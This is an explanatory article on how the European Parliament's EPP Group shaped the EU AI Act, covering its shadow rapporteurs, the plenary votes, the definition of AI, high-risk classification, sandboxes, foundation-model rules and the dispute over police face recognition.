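# The EPP Group in the European Parliament and the EU AI Act

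## The EPP Group, its negotiators and how the AI Act was passed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It sets duties for those who develop, sell and use AI systems, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. The European People's Party Group (EPP Group), the centre-right group in the European Parliament, helped to negotiate the act. It is the Parliament's largest group. According to the European Parliament, it held 188 of the 720 seats (26 per cent) when the newly elected Parliament first met in July 2024, while the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) held 136. By mid-2026 the EPP Group had 185 members. Because it lacks a majority, it needs votes from other groups to pass legislation.

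The group is distinct from the EPP, the European party to which most of its members' national parties belong. Manfred Weber, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), has led the group since 2014 and the party since 2022, Eunews reports. The two admit members separately. In June 2024 fourteen newly elected MEPs, seven of them from the Hungarian opposition party Tisza, joined the group while their parties stayed outside the EPP. According to *The Populars formally welcome 14 new members to the EU Parliament* (Baccini, 2024), applicants to the group need the support of a majority of its members, whereas a single member party can veto another party's entry to the EPP. This distinction matters because EPP politicians also sit in the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, and in national governments, which bargained with the Parliament over it, and these politicians do not answer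 to the group.

### What the Act regulates

The Act bans the uses of AI at the top of its scale. The European Parliament's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists among them social scoring (rating people by their conduct or character), AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Act also bans predictive policing based solely on profiling a person, and live face recognition by police except in listed cases.

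High-risk systems rank below the banned ones, and firms may sell them only if they meet strict requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or if it serves a listed purpose in a field such as hiring, education, banking, policing, border control or the courts. These systems must keep logs of their use, meet accuracy standards and allow human oversight, and their risks must be assessed and reduced. People whose rights a high-risk system affects can complain and ask for an explanation of the decision.

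The Act also imposes lighter transparency duties, for example by requiring anyone who publishes a deepfake to label it. It imposes few or no duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

The Commission's original proposal had no separate tier for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which are trained on broad data and can serve many uses. In 2023 the Parliament added duties for these models, which it called foundation models, and how to regulate them became a main dispute in the final talks. The final law requires their developers to comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks and report serious incidents.

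### How a law passes, and what a shadow rapporteur does

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the standard route for EU laws. The Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must then agree on an identical text. In the Parliament, the proposal goes first to the committee responsible for the subject. One MEP there, the rapporteur, drafts the Parliament's position and later leads its negotiators. Only one political group can hold this post for each committee's report. *Top-down or bottom-up* (Häge and Ringe, 2020) describes how the groups bid for it with points they receive in proportion to their seats. Each other group may appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal on its behalf.

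After the committee votes, the Parliament needs a mandate to negotiate. Sometimes the committee's report serves as the mandate, but for the AI Act the full Parliament, known as the plenary, voted on the text first. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed talks called trilogues. They work from a document with a column for each institution's position and another for the compromise. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 term, during which the Parliament and the Council settled 86 per cent of their laws at first reading. A deal goes back to the committee and then to the plenary. MEPs may in principle still amend it there, but any change would reopen the talks with the Council and put the deal at risk.

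A shadow rapporteur coordinates the group's amendments, negotiates compromises with the rapporteur, sits in the trilogue team and advises colleagues how to vote. This can give a shadow considerable power. Häge and Ringe cite an earlier case in which several shadows joined forces and sidelined a stubborn rapporteur in talks with the Council. A shadow cannot, however, write the first draft, lead the team or block a text for which the other groups have the votes. Del Monte adds that, since a reform in July 2024, a shadow may not preside over the negotiating team either, because that role belongs to the committee's chair or a vice-chair.

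MEPs largely volunteer to be shadow rapporteurs on laws that interest them, and group leaders mostly do not hand-pick them. Häge and Ringe found this by interviewing ten people in and around the Parliament and analysing appointments from 2009 to 2014. The group's coordinator in the committee steps in when two members want the same post. If the same held for the AI Act, the EPP's negotiators cared about AI policy but did not necessarily hold views near the middle of their group. Their speeches and amendments are good evidence of what the group pressed for in the talks, but the votes are better evidence of what its other members would accept.

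### The EPP's negotiators

The Parliament gave the AI Act jointly to its committees on the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE). Both rapporteurs came from groups other than the EPP. IMCO's was Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe.

The EPP Group therefore had two shadow rapporteurs. Deirdre Clune of Ireland negotiated for it in IMCO and Axel Voss of Germany in LIBE, according to the EPP Group's *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023). A third EPP member, Eva Maydell of Bulgaria, drafted the opinion of the industry committee (ITRE), which Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* dates to 14 June 2022. An opinion is a lesser document that puts one committee's proposed changes before the committees in charge. Maydell's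 proposals included a narrower definition of AI and more help for small firms.

### Voss's report on AI

Voss had already worked on AI as rapporteur of the Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which ran from 2020 to 2022. Maydell was the EPP Group's coordinator on the committee. Its task was to study what AI would mean for Europe and recommend what to do, but it could not write law. It organised its report around six cases: health, the green transition, external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. On 22 March 2022 the committee adopted Voss's draft by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to Agence Europe, the draft described the current situation and set out a roadmap to 2030 for closing the EU's gap in AI while protecting fundamental rights and democracy.

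The committee found that Europe had fallen behind, according to the text as the EPP Group later reprinted it. Europe was investing far less than the United States or China in digital markets, though its AI research remained fairly competitive. Only eight of the world's top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. The committee warned that if the EU did not act quickly, it would end up following rules and standards that others had set. The committee wanted much more public and private investment, a complete digital single market, and laws that put no unjustified barriers in the way of European firms, especially start-ups and small companies.

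The committee considered most AI systems then in use fairly harmless, giving machine translation and repetitive factory robots as examples. It thought many fears about AI rested on hypothetical ideas such as superintelligence. But it accepted that AI without safeguards had already caused racial and sex discrimination, and it called for full human oversight and regulation wherever a particular use put fundamental rights at high risk. It wanted legal duties to depend on the likelihood and severity of harm. These positions contain much of the EPP's later argument over the AI Act, that a short list of dangerous uses deserves firm rules and that broader rules would put Europe further behind.

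In the plenary, 495 MEPs voted for the resolution, 34 voted against it and 102 abstained. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, all 155 EPP members who voted supported it, as did 132 of the 133 S&D members who voted. Most members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), to the EPP's right, abstained, and most members of The Left voted against it.

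It is harder to say how much the report shaped the AI Act. In their introduction to the reprint, Maydell and Voss wrote that the group's approach had greatly influenced the Act, and they credited the group with pushing for regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which a firm tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it), exemptions for research and open-source software, and support for smaller companies. All of these have counterparts in the final law. But the idea of sorting AI by risk did not come from Voss's report, because the Commission had published its proposal, with its bans and high-risk list, eleven months before the AIDA committee voted. In his foreword, Weber also connects the committee's work with guardrails for systems such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months after the Parliament adopted the report, and the committee had described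 the AI of its day as able to solve only clearly defined tasks in narrow domains. The rules on foundation models came from the later negotiations.

### From proposal to law

The main steps were these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act, the date given in EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021).
- December 2022: the Council adopts its position, as Chambers notes.
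- 11 May 2023: IMCO and LIBE approve the joint report by Benifei and Tudorache.
- 14 June 2023: the plenary adopts the Parliament's position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Trilogues begin the same evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.
- June to October 2023: negotiators hold trilogues in June, July, September and October, by the record of the European Parliament (2023).
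- 8 December 2023: the Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement.
- 13 March 2024: the plenary approves the agreement.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

After the June 2023 vote, Tudorache asked the plenary to send the file back to the committees for negotiation, and it agreed, according to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023). Under the Parliament's rules, the text the plenary had just approved then became the mandate for the trilogues. As members of the negotiating team, Clune and Voss therefore helped to defend that text, including any parts their own group had opposed.

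The Act's duties were to take effect in stages after it entered into force. The bans were to apply after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after twelve. The Parliament's press release gave a single period of 36 months for high-risk systems, but the published law allowed 36 months, until August 2027, for AI in regulated products and 24 months, until August 2026, for listed uses such as hiring. The EU postponed both dates in 2026.

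### How united the group was

The EPP was least united in the committee vote of May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 26 EPP members voting for the text, including Clune and Maydell. Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, both from Sweden's Moderate Party, voted against, and Andreas Schwab of Germany abstained. Voss does not appear in the list. Across all groups, 83 members voted for, 7 voted against and 12 abstained, although CYBERSEC Forum's *European Parliament’s Leading Committees give green-light to the AI Act* (2023) puts the votes in favour at 84. The S&D had no dissenters, while three Renew members abstained.

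The roll call does not record why Tobé voted as he did, but his earlier amendments suggest some reasons. Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces the long series he proposed in June 2022. He wanted the law to call for a "permissive legislative framework" that would not divert money from research to compliance. He also proposed exempting high-risk systems from the Act's specific requirements where rules for their own sector already covered them, and deleting the ban on live face recognition by police. The committees' text of May 2023 instead made that ban stricter than the Commission's. Kokalari's vote is of interest mainly because she later co-led the Parliament's work on the 2026 law that delayed parts of the Act.

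Ten months later there was hardly any dissent left. On 13 March 2024 the plenary approved the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* breaks the result down by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPP | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| S&D | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
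| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| ECR | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-attached | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

Of the EPP members who voted, 97 per cent supported the Act, a higher share than in Renew, even though a Renew member had co-written the Parliament's position. By March 2024, however, the choice was between accepting this text and reopening the deal, so an MEP who disliked a dozen of its articles could still reasonably vote for it.

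The EPP Group could not have stopped the Act on its own by voting no. If all 153 of its members who voted for the Act had switched sides, it would still have passed by 370 votes to 199. If the ECR and Identity and Democracy members who voted for it had switched as well, it would have passed by 291 to 278. Most of the group's leverage over the content therefore came earlier, in the amendments and the trilogues.

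## The group's case on scope, small firms and foundation models

The EPP Group argued that the law should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same statistical method can sort spam or rank job applicants, but only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Regulating the method would burden the makers of both tools, rather than only the maker of the one that ranks applicants. In the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023), issued on the day of the committee vote, Voss called the Act the right step but complained that some people had a "fear-driven approach" that stifled the technology.

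Voss also wanted to spare small firms and start-ups unnecessary paperwork. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs someone to read the law, document the system and keep the records however many customers it has. Large firms can absorb that cost, and the largest in AI are mostly American or Chinese. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*, Voss warned in November 2021 that if Europe did not act, "our companies will be sidelined". In May 2023 he said European industry was still not getting the chance it needed to keep up.

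The EPP (2024), the party rather than the group, took the same line in its manifesto for the 2024 European elections. It wanted Europe to lead in AI and not "hinder it through over-regulation". It promised to cut the regulatory burden of EU law by a third, scrap two old rules for every new one, and create a commissioner's post solely for small firms and red tape. It also called for AI that met ethical standards and respected fundamental rights, and for a "CERN for AI", a shared research centre named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

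The party's own figures weaken the case against regulation somewhat, because they describe a gap that opened before the Act existed. It reported that Europe invested half as much in AI as the United States and that European companies spent around €147 billion less on research than North American ones between 2017 and 2022. The Act could still make the gap harder to close, as Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, argues in detail in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*. He warned in 2024 that legal uncertainty was deterring European companies from developing AI, and that many would pay for outside certification the law did not require. But he also blamed a shortage of talent and computing power and an unfinished single market, none of which lighter rules would fix.

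### Which software counts as AI

Every duty for AI systems depends on how Article 3 defines "AI system". In 2021 the Commission proposed to cover any software that used a technique from an annexed list and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, but also statistical, search and optimisation methods, which ordinary software has used for decades.

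When MEPs debated the definition of AI in May 2022, Clune said that industry and academics found the definitions hard to interpret, and Voss wanted the law to focus on autonomous systems. Tudorache, the liberal co-rapporteur, defended a broad definition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. He feared that a narrow one would leave gaps that let firms use AI without oversight.

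Maydell proposed using the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), she argued that the OECD had developed its definition with governments, companies and civil society, and that the EU could hardly set a global standard with a definition its allies did not share. Using the OECD's definition would also spare businesses from dealing with one definition inside the Union and another outside it, she argued.

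Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces further amendments in which she went beyond the OECD. She wanted the law's preamble to distinguish AI from "classic software systems" and from transparent techniques such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a set of weighted factors. Lenders commonly use logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. Excluding the technique would have opened the kind of gap Tudorache feared, because a person refused a loan has the same interest in a fair score whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it. An auditor can inspect a simple formula far more easily, though.

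The industry committee's final text appears in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act* quotes the definition that became law. The main differences are these:

| | Commission, 2021 | Industry committee, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Software | A machine-based system | A machine-based system |
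| Technical test | Uses a technique on the annexed list | None in the definition itself | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Objectives | Set by humans | Set by humans | Explicit or implicit |
| Adapts after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Possible, but not required |

The committee's wording was closer to the OECD's than the Commission's was, but not clearly narrower. The committee dropped the list from the definition, so its scope depended on the word "autonomy", which the committee defined as not being limited to pre-set instructions. The final Act relies on inference instead, which excludes programs that only follow rules people have written. Logistic regression learns its weights from data, so the Act's definition does not clearly exclude it.

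Maydell asked the negotiators to follow the OECD if it revised its definition of AI while the law was still under discussion. The OECD revised it in 2023, and the final text follows the new version.

### How a listed use can escape the high-risk class

The Commission had proposed treating every system with a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, as high-risk. Maydell wanted a system to qualify only if it served a sector where significant harm was to be expected and its particular use made such harm likely. The Parliament's 2023 text also required a "significant" risk, which Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* describes as a matter of severity, duration and probability. In the trilogues, according to a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2023), the governments proposed that listed systems should be high-risk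 unless, exceptionally, they posed no significant risk.

Article 6(3) of the Act keeps that default. A provider, meaning the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name, can take the system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
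- it improves the result of work a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work, always remains high-risk.

Suppose a company sells two recruitment tools. One converts CVs to a common layout, with education before work history. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, but the company can treat this tool as outside the high-risk class because it performs a narrow procedural task and leaves the judgement to the recruiter. The other tool scores applicants from their CVs and ranks them. It stays high-risk because it influences who gets an interview and because evaluating individuals from their personal data is profiling. A layout tool that also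 labels some applicants "senior" would be harder to classify, and its maker would have a commercial reason to describe the labelling as formatting.

Civil society groups objected to this incentive. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a statement with 118 organisations, they protested that a company subject to the law would decide for itself whether the law applied. They wanted the Commission's automatic rule back. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reports that the Parliament's own lawyers also had reservations. Their document had less formal weight than some accounts suggested. In *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023), Alexander Schmalenberger reports that he requested it and the Parliament told him its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October 2023.

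The leading MEPs kept the filter but added safeguards. Profiling would stay high-risk, authorities could reassess a system and fine a firm for misclassifying it, and the Commission could adjust the criteria. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a firm that uses the filter must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before selling it. These safeguards partly answer the objection, since a false classification leaves a record and can lead to a fine. But the firm still decides first, and an authority may not check its decision until people are using the system. The Parliament's June 2023 text was stricter. It required the firm to notify the authority, which then had three months to object.

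The filter's effect depends on how many systems would otherwise be high-risk, and estimates vary widely. Zenner put the share at 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which examined systems used in companies, classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent, so the high-risk share in that sample could be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 study came before the filter and drew mainly on industrial systems.

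The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later and larger count with funding from the Bavarian digital ministry, covers 628 German AI start-ups. Of the 559 that the institute could classify, 25.4 per cent were high-risk, 26.3 per cent had only transparency duties and 48.3 per cent were low-risk. The researchers classified each start-up by its riskiest use, so the share of systems that are high-risk could be much lower. But the share of firms is more relevant to the EPP's argument about small companies, and a quarter is well above Zenner's range.

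### Sandboxes and small firms

Maydell's opinion for the industry committee gave the fullest account of what the group wanted for these companies. The committee adopted it by 61 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022), so support came from far beyond the EPP.

Maydell's main proposal concerned regulatory sandboxes. The Commission had let each country decide whether to set one up. The opinion called for an EU-wide programme under the Commission, which would help countries with little experience and let the others build on theirs. It distinguished "physical" sandboxes for AI inside products from "cyber" sandboxes for stand-alone software. Participants would get help with compliance research, standards documents and impact assessments, as well as lists of investors. Maydell wanted start-ups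 to build compliance into their products from the design stage instead of paying to add it later. The committee also wanted to make sandboxes compulsory for countries "as a next step".

The final Act made sandboxes compulsory from the start, requiring every member state to have at least one, originally by August 2026. Small firms get priority and generally pay nothing. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith escapes fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes to others. The Act did not include the separate programme with its two types of sandbox.

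The opinion also proposed that authorities scale the fees for conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) to a firm's size and stage of development, and that the Commission regularly review small firms' compliance costs and work to lower them. The Act contains versions of both measures and adds a lower ceiling on fines for small companies. In 2026 the EU extended part of this relief to somewhat larger firms.

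Maydell had less success with her proposal for a European benchmarking authority, which would have decided how to measure the accuracy and robustness of AI systems. Her draft suggested either a new institute or a subgroup of the EU's AI board. The committee reduced this to non-binding guidance, and under the final Act the Commission only has to encourage benchmarks. The Commission had also wanted training data to be "free of errors and complete", but the committee asked only for best efforts. The final Act has a similar qualification, though the EPP can't take sole credit because the Council had proposed one too.

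### Foundation models

Foundation models do not fit a law that regulates uses, because a developer can release a model without knowing whether customers will use it to write advertisements or screen job applicants. Under the Commission's proposal, duties would have fallen mainly on whoever gave the model a high-risk purpose.

The Parliament's 2023 position also placed duties on the model's developer. Developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models for performance, safety and cybersecurity, and document data sources, capabilities, limitations and test results. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, explain that the duties fall on developers because a flaw such as language bias is best addressed early, whatever product the model ends up in. A developer that broke the rules risked a fine of up to €10 million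 or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Clune said in May 2023 that the EPP Group had wanted clear rules for foundation models "from the start", and that the Parliament had included the group's proposal. Some evidence supports this. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Maydell proposed in a draft opinion that providers of general-purpose AI give small customers technical expertise and register in the EU database. Two months later, Tudorache was still assuring such providers that they would bear no regulatory burden. Yet Maydell's draft also placed the main legal responsibility on the customer who gave the system a purpose, and her passage on general-purpose AI is missing from the opinion the committee adopted. The EPP can fairly claim an early role in the duty to share information, but its claim to the duties on testing and risk is harder to establish.

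The group's reason for supporting these rules was largely commercial. In Zenner's example, the German software company SAP builds a recruitment system on an OpenAI model, and the city of Hamburg uses the system when a job seeker applies. SAP has to meet the high-risk requirements, but it cannot explain or test the model if OpenAI shares no information about it. If the law bound only SAP and Hamburg, the American supplier would escape regulation while its European customers risked heavy fines. Zenner feared that this would concentrate the market further.

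He also thought the most powerful models needed additional duties on risk and security. He listed eleven models that would probably have qualified in 2023, and no EU company had developed any of them. Judging by that list, the strictest rules would have placed no burden on European developers, while European customers would have gained safer and better-documented models. This made it easier for a group worried about competitiveness to support binding rules.

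### The November 2023 dispute

France, Germany and Italy took the opposite position. On 18 November 2023 they circulated a paper asking that foundation models follow a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Sanctions would come only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the danger came from how people apply AI rather than from the underlying technology, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

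The governments were using the EPP's own principle to oppose a rule the EPP supported. They also had companies to protect, above all Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) points out.

The Parliament's negotiators, who included shadow rapporteurs from both the EPP and the Greens, refused to rely on a code alone. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that, after talks failed on 27 November, they would accept a code if the Act also obliged every developer to give its customers the technical information they needed to comply. They also insisted on binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risks. The EPP's negotiators could take this position with little conflict within their own political family, since EPP parties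 led none of the three governments, although Forza Italia was in Italy's coalition.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, wanted similar rules to the EPP Group and agreed that the governments' plan would shift the burden onto small firms further down the chain. It also argued on safety grounds that a model could give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens, and that a flaw in one model would spread to every product built on it. The EPP Group rarely made these safety arguments, and Voss's AIDA report had treated many fears about AI as hypothetical. According to the EPP Group, Clune said when the talks ended in December that regulating foundation models was "not inherently anti-innovation" and could attract investment by making AI more reliable.

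The agreement has two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and give companies that build on them the information they need, in addition to meeting the copyright duties. The Act waives the documentation and information duties for free and open-source models, unless they pose a systemic risk. The second tier covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers of these models also have a cybersecurity duty, alongside the duties of evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting.

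The Parliament thus kept its binding rules but accepted a narrower scope for them. Its 2023 text had applied risk and testing duties to all foundation models. The final Act applies the heavier duties only to the most powerful models, much as Spain, which chaired the Council, had suggested before the three governments intervened.

### The code of practice

The Act kept the governments' code but changed its role. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way. Zenner encouraged companies to help draft the code because the Commission would rely on their expertise.

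By early 2025 Commission officials were discussing whether to make some of the requirements for powerful models voluntary, according to Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*. Several MEPs who had worked on the Act, together with Carme Artigas, a former Spanish digitalisation minister, called this "dangerous" in a letter to the Commission's digital chief. They warned that a model whose provider adopted extreme political positions or helped foreign interference could deeply disrupt Europe's economy and democracy. Joel Kaplan of Meta, by contrast, called the draft code's requirements "unworkable and technically unfeasible".

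The digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, was a Finnish EPP politician who had sat in the group until 2024. She replied that the code should help industry and small firms without creating new barriers, and that the EU remained committed to a safe and democratic digital environment. She put the EPP's concern for small companies first but did not say which duties she would keep binding.

The Future of Life Institute, which advocates for AI safety, argued in 2023 that companies can ignore a voluntary code or pick the parts they like, and that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving its code on disinformation. This objection is weaker when binding law backs the code, because a developer that rejects the code must still meet the AI Act's requirements. But the law's effect depends on enforcement, and the Act gave the Commission no power to fine model developers until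 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply.

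## Police face recognition, liability, copyright and personal data

The EPP Group sided with the rest of the Parliament against three national governments on foundation models. On police face recognition, it was closer to the governments because it wanted fewer limits on the police than most other groups. Voss asked for more law on compensation for harm caused by AI than the Commission would propose, and he wanted AI developers to pay for the creative work they train on. He wanted lighter personal data rules for most companies and stricter ones for a few.

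### Police face recognition

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. Police can do it live ("real-time") or on recordings ("post"). A live system converts each passing face into a set of numbers, compares that set with the sets for people on a watch list, and alerts an officer when two sets are similar enough.

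The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime, including missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They could also use it to look for suspects in any offence on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Parliament's committees deleted all three exceptions.

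The EPP Group had long opposed a full ban on live identification, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification*. It still saw risks in the technology. In 2020 Geoffroy Didier, a French member, cited face recognition as an example of a technology that needed stricter rules than a leisure app on a phone, according to the EPP Group. But he and his colleagues thought police should be able to use it in emergencies.

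In a separate vote on 11 May 2023, the committees rejected the group's amendment to allow live use. The group did obtain a concession on recorded footage. The Parliament's text banned identification from recordings too, but *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes one exception, for police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, disliked this concession, arguing in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that searching recordings can do as much harm as searching live video.

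The EPP Group then reopened the question of live use. By the 7 June deadline, it had tabled plenary amendments to allow live use for finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and detecting criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). The group reportedly did so over the objections of its own members in charge of the file.

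### Whether the EPP broke a deal

Benifei, the S&D co-rapporteur, accused the EPP of going back on the committees' compromise. "It's better to respect pacts," he said after the vote. "Otherwise, you lose face." The European Parliament's roll call of the committee vote gives his complaint some support. Didier and Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, both defended the amendments in the plenary but had voted for the committees' text a month earlier.

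The EPP replied that it had kept the right to table the amendments. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations*, citing Euractiv, reports that the four main groups agreed in April not to table amendments but gave the EPP an exception for remote biometric identification. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports that the group had some flexibility. According to The European Conservative, other groups denied that such an arrangement existed. If it did exist, Benifei's charge is convincing only if the arrangement covered just the committee vote, which the EPP had already lost, and not the plenary.

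### The argument over live use

Lenaers told the plenary that the Commission's proposal had been "very balanced" and that the EPP only wanted to restore the proposal's targeted exceptions. Didier said other groups were putting ideology before safety, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’*. The EPP also proposed a recital, a passage in the law's preamble, stating that in extraordinary circumstances the benefits to society, particularly to children's safety, could outweigh the risks.

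The main objection was that the police must scan everyone who walks past a camera to find even one person, as the German Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer pointed out in *Historic vote* (2023). He added that many people are always wanted under a warrant, so the police would always have a reason to scan. An exception for suspects could therefore justify near-permanent scanning, whereas the search for a missing child is at least a specific case that ends.

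Breyer also said that false alarm rates ran as high as 99 per cent. Even accurate software can produce such a rate, because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watch list. Suppose cameras in a station scan 100,000 people in a day, ten of whom are wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will produce about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so at least nine in ten alerts will be false. Officers can reduce the harm by checking each alert before acting on it, but the police will still have stopped or scrutinised many innocent people.

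Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian S&D member, doubted that the technology would catch the right people, because those who want to hide will manage to. Amnesty International (2023) went further, saying that no safeguard could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. That position also rules out the court-approved use of recordings, which most of the Parliament accepted.

The EPP's strongest argument was that live scanning can be proportionate. A court could reasonably decide that saving a kidnapped child's life justifies a few hours of scanning at one station, but a total ban would prevent it from considering the case. Support for exceptions also went beyond the centre-right. Margrethe Vestager, the Danish liberal who was then a Commission vice-president, favoured limited live use in cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament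 approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. But the EPP's third purpose, finding wanted suspects, is harder to defend as proportionate because it concerns routine police work as well as emergencies.

### The vote and the final law

On 14 June 2023 the plenary upheld the full ban by 335 votes to 235 and rejected the EPP's recital by 327 to 233, as Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report. EDRi gives 94 as the largest majority in any of the biometric votes, which matches the margin on the recital but not the reported margin of 100 on the ban. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists ten separate votes on Article 5, which covers banned uses, so EDRi may have counted a different set. The EPP had fewer than 180 members at the time, so if the reported figures are right, at least 55 of the 235 votes against the ban came from outside the group.

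Most EPP members still voted for the Parliament's text as a whole. In Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*, Benifei predicted that the group would be constructive in the trilogues. Clune and Voss, bound by the Parliament's mandate, then faced governments that wanted wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed. Only some governments disagreed, and EDRi names Austria and Germany as open critics of the Council's position.

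The final Act restored exceptions for all three purposes. Article 5 allows live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of them:

| Purpose | Commission, 2021 | EPP amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding people | Victims of crime, including missing children | Missing people | Missing people, and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation |
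| Preventing threats | Terrorist attack or imminent threat to life or safety | Terrorist attack | Terrorist attack or imminent threat to life or safety |
| Finding suspects | Offences on the arrest-warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant | Sixteen listed kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The Parliament's mandate had allowed none of these uses, so the final law is much closer to the EPP's amendments. It is narrower than the Commission's proposal mainly on suspects, because the proposal used the arrest-warrant list, which has 32 kinds of offence and includes fraud. EDRi had mocked the Commission's draft for allowing cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. The final law's shorter list may not rule this out entirely, because it still includes environmental crime.

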